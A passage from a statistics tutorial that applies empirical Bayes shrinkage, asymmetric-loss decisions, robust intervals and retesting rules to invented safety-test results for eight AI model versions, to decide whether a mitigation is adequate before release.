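Shrinkage changes the answer completely. If the mean of G is 7.2 points and its standard deviation t is 3.1, the posterior for version E has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 2.6. The chance of harm is then

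> Φ(−4.64/2.64) = Φ(−1.76) = 4%

If E belongs with the other versions, a release decision should start from the 4% probability of harm. Of the versions drawn from G that scored -2 in a test of this size, the mitigation would do harm on about 4%. The 66% comes from a prior under which a 50-point increase in unsafe behaviour is as plausible as a 7-point reduction. But if E is the first version with a new kind of safety training, the other seven results may be weak evidence about it, and a figure near 66% is more reasonable.

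The developer may be unsure whether E belongs to the pool. Suppose that, before seeing the result, the developer puts a 10% chance on E being a different kind of model, for which the effect is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. A result of -2 is about 1.8 times as probable for such a model as for a member of the pool, so the chance that E is a different kind of model rises to 16%, and the overall chance of harm is 14%. If the developer had started from 50% instead of 10%, the overall chance of harm would be 42%.

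Even if version E belongs in the pool, the 4% estimate understates the uncertainty, because eight results are too few to estimate t precisely. The chance of harm is 0.1% with the maximum-likelihood estimates and 17% with the unweighted method of moments. Averaging over t with the half-normal prior used earlier gives 9%. The pool may also be biased. If developers publish weak results a tenth as often as strong ones, the corrected mean is 3.5 points and E's chance of harm is 23%.

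### When the two kinds of error have different costs

The posterior mean is the best estimate under squared error, which penalises an overestimate of 3 points as much as an underestimate of 3. Chen gives the general rule of choosing the action with the smallest posterior expected loss. In a safety decision, the loss is often very lopsided, because releasing a model with a failed safeguard can do far more harm than an unnecessary delay.

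Suppose the developer can release version E with the mitigation or delay it to build a stronger one. The mitigation is adequate if it reduces unsafe behaviour by at least 2 points. Releasing with an inadequate mitigation costs 10 units, delaying when the mitigation was adequate costs 1 unit, and the right choice costs nothing. The posterior mean of 4.6 is well above 2, so a developer who looks only at the mean will release. The whole posterior puts the chance of an effect below 2 points at 16%, which gives

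> expected cost of releasing = 10 × 0.16 = 1.6
>
> expected cost of delaying = 1 × 0.84 = 0.84

The developer should therefore delay. Proceeding with an inadequate effect is ten times as bad as delaying unnecessarily, so delay is better whenever the chance of an inadequate effect exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If the two errors were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50%, and the developer could decide correctly by comparing the posterior mean with 2 points.

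Version B has a posterior mean of 4.9 points, and its precise test leaves only a 4% chance of an effect below 2 points. The developer should release B and delay E, although their shrunken estimates differ by only 0.3 points.

If harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, and overestimating by one point is ten times as harmful as underestimating by one point, the best single estimate is the posterior's 9th percentile, which is 1.1 points for version E and 2.7 for version B.

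### Limiting the shrinkage

Shrinkage makes its largest errors on cases that really are exceptional. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out that such cases also reduce the total benefit of the James–Stein method. They make the group look more varied, so the method shrinks the other estimates less.

Efron and Morris proposed limited-translation estimators, which follow the shrinkage rule but never move an estimate more than a set distance from its raw value. In their baseball example, ordinary shrinkage could give one player an expected squared error 4.6 times that of his raw average. A limit of 0.68 standard errors reduced this worst case to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the expected reduction in error from shrinkage. The limit raised Roberto Clemente's estimate from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. But it made the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, who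 batted .178 early on and .316 afterwards. His error was already the largest under ordinary shrinkage, and the limit increased it by more than a third.

*Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) likens these estimators to test-then-pool methods, which use outside data only if a test finds no conflict with the new data. When the conflict is large, a limited-translation estimate stays a fixed distance from the raw result, whereas a test-then-pool estimate switches abruptly from pooled to unpooled.

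A heavy-tailed prior has a similar effect because it makes exceptional effects more plausible from the start. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) compares three priors on the baseball data. A normal prior pulls every player the same fraction of the way to the mean. With a double-exponential prior, the pull levels off for extreme results, and with a Cauchy prior it eventually falls toward zero. Clemente's estimate was .290 with the normal prior, .304 with the double exponential and .314 with the Cauchy.

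They also show that changing the prior can be equivalent to changing the loss. If w(θ) is the weight that the loss gives to squared errors when the true effect is θ, the best estimate is

> average of w(θ) × θ over the posterior / average of w(θ) over the posterior

Multiplying the prior by w gives the same result, so an analyst who cares more about errors on versions far from the mean can keep squared error and use a heavier-tailed prior.

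The table shows the results of both methods on the invented data. The limit is one standard error, and the Cauchy prior has the same centre and quartiles as the normal one.

| Method | Version E, estimate | Version E, chance of harm | Version C, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw result, flat prior | -2.0 | 66% | 20.0 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 4.6 | 4% | 8.9 |
| Shrinkage limited to one standard error | 3.0 | – | 12.0 |
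| Cauchy prior | 3.5 | 19% | 10.5 |

Both methods give more weight to version E's bad result, but they also give more weight to version C's impressive one. C's result should get less weight if its developer published it because it was impressive.

The evidence for heavy tails is encouraging but limited. In Pericchi and Perez's comparison, the Cauchy prior reduced total squared error by 5%, and its 80% prediction interval, unlike the normal prior's, included Clemente's later average. However, the normal priors scored slightly better on two standard criteria for comparing models, and Efron and Morris had deliberately chosen a sample that included an exceptional hitter. Ganong and colleagues were able to reject a normal distribution of effects in three of their four larger collections of economic studies. Eight results are too few for such a test, so the analyst has to choose the tails by judgement.

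### Intervals that allow for a wrong prior

After shrinkage, the usual 95% interval for version E runs from -0.5 to 9.8 points, but it assumes that G is normal. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) proves that if G has another shape, the coverage of such intervals, meaning how often they contain the true effect, can be as low as 74%. Coverage can fall furthest when shrinkage is heavy. The paper's rule of thumb is that coverage falls by less than 5 percentage points if shrinkage keeps at least 30% of a result's distance from the mean. Shrinkage keeps 28% of that distance for version E, so coverage could fall to about 90%, and 13% for version C, so coverage could fall to about 86%.

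Their alternative, the robust interval, is centred on the shrunken estimate and is wide enough to keep its stated coverage even under the worst G with the estimated spread. For version E, it runs from -3.2 to 12.4, which is about 50% wider than the usual interval after shrinkage but still narrower than the raw interval of -11.8 to 7.8. In large collections, the analyst can also estimate how heavy the tails of G are and use this to narrow the robust interval. If G is in fact normal, the result is at most about 11% wider than the usual interval, except where shrinkage keeps less than a tenth of the distance between the raw estimate and the value it is shrunk towards.

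The guarantee holds on average across all versions. The intervals fail most often for versions whose true effects are far from the mean, and the shrunken estimates for those versions are also worse than the raw results. If a developer worries that a group of versions is atypical, Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding the group's defining characteristic to the model. The guarantee then holds on average within each group, provided there are enough results to estimate the group's mean.

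The theory also assumes a large collection. In simulations with 100 units and normal errors, the robust intervals had average coverage of at least about 92%, while average coverage for the usual intervals fell to 79% in the worst case. The simulations did not include collections as small as eight.

### Retesting after a surprise

These adjustments add no evidence about version E, but a retest would. The developer could commit in advance to retesting whenever a result conflicts with the pool. Identifying a conflict requires the check that Ganong and colleagues describe, which is whether the new estimate could plausibly have come from the distribution of past effects. Based on the other seven results, the predicted result for version E is 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.9 that accounts for test noise, real differences between versions and error in the mean. The actual result of -2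 is 1.7 standard deviations below the prediction, and a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten.

A rule that requires a gap of 1.96 standard deviations would not trigger a retest here. It would also miss most real failures in a test this noisy. If the mitigation did nothing on version E, the rule would trigger a retest only 23% of the time.

A better question is whether a retest could change the decision. In the release example, suppose the developer retests version E with a standard error of 2, which takes about six times as many prompts as the original test. If m and t are correct, the new result has a 60% chance of justifying E's release. The expected loss falls from 0.84 units to 0.38, so the retest is worth running if the loss from running it is less than about half the loss from an unnecessary delay.

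The developer has to combine the old and new results, because replacing only the disappointing results with retests is another form of selection. If the retest also gave -2, the chance of harm would be 40% even after shrinkage. If it gave 5, the chance would be about 0.1%.

### Ranking and counting versions

A regulator may want to know how many of the eight versions the mitigation helps a lot or hardly at all. The raw estimates are too spread out to give the right count, and the shrunken ones are too bunched. To count versions beyond a threshold, the regulator should add up each version's posterior probability of being beyond it. With the DerSimonian–Laird values of m and t, the three methods give:

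| Number of versions | Raw estimates | Shrunken estimates | Summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction of at least 10 points | 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Reduction below 2 points | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

No shrunken estimate reaches 10 points, although one or two of the true effects probably do. These counts depend on the assumed shape of G, as any estimate of a share does.

The best ranking also depends on its purpose. Version C ranks second by shrunken estimate, just ahead of F and about a point ahead of H. But its estimate is so uncertain that it drops to fourth, behind A, F and H, when versions are ranked by the chance that their effect is below 2 points. A developer who wants to avoid inadequate mitigations should rank them by that chance.

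Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, designed triple-goal estimates as a compromise for people who must publish a single set of numbers. *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* tries to make these estimates less sensitive to a wrong prior by estimating G without assuming its shape, which again requires a large collection. A regulator who can publish the full posteriors doesn't need the compromise, because readers can calculate whatever they need from them.

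### Does an average over past models bear on a new one?

A developer could object to using shrinkage at all, arguing that version E has its own training and its own failures, so a mitigation's effects on seven other models are not evidence about its effect on this one. This objection is strongest for a new kind of model. The malicious-code test gives it some support, because one reminder almost eliminated failures in some models and did nothing in others.

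Van Zwet and colleagues answer a similar objection to their use of the Cochrane trials. They say that the pooled distribution is a way to calibrate a judgement and does not replace other analyses. The pooled probability of success can serve as a lower bound for someone with extra reasons for optimism about a trial, and as an upper bound for someone with reasons for pessimism.

If a developer knows of a training change that might weaken the mitigation in version E, they should treat the pooled chance of harm as a minimum. Including the uncertainty in t raises that minimum from 4% to 9%, and it is higher still if weak results are missing from the pool. A full analysis would provide more than a minimum, but the developer still can't use the other versions' good results to argue that the risk is only 4%.

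The objection also applies to the 66%, which depends on a prior that treats enormous effects as no less likely than small ones. A developer who rejects the pool still has to say what range of effects is plausible for version E, or run a test large enough that the answer hardly depends on that choice.
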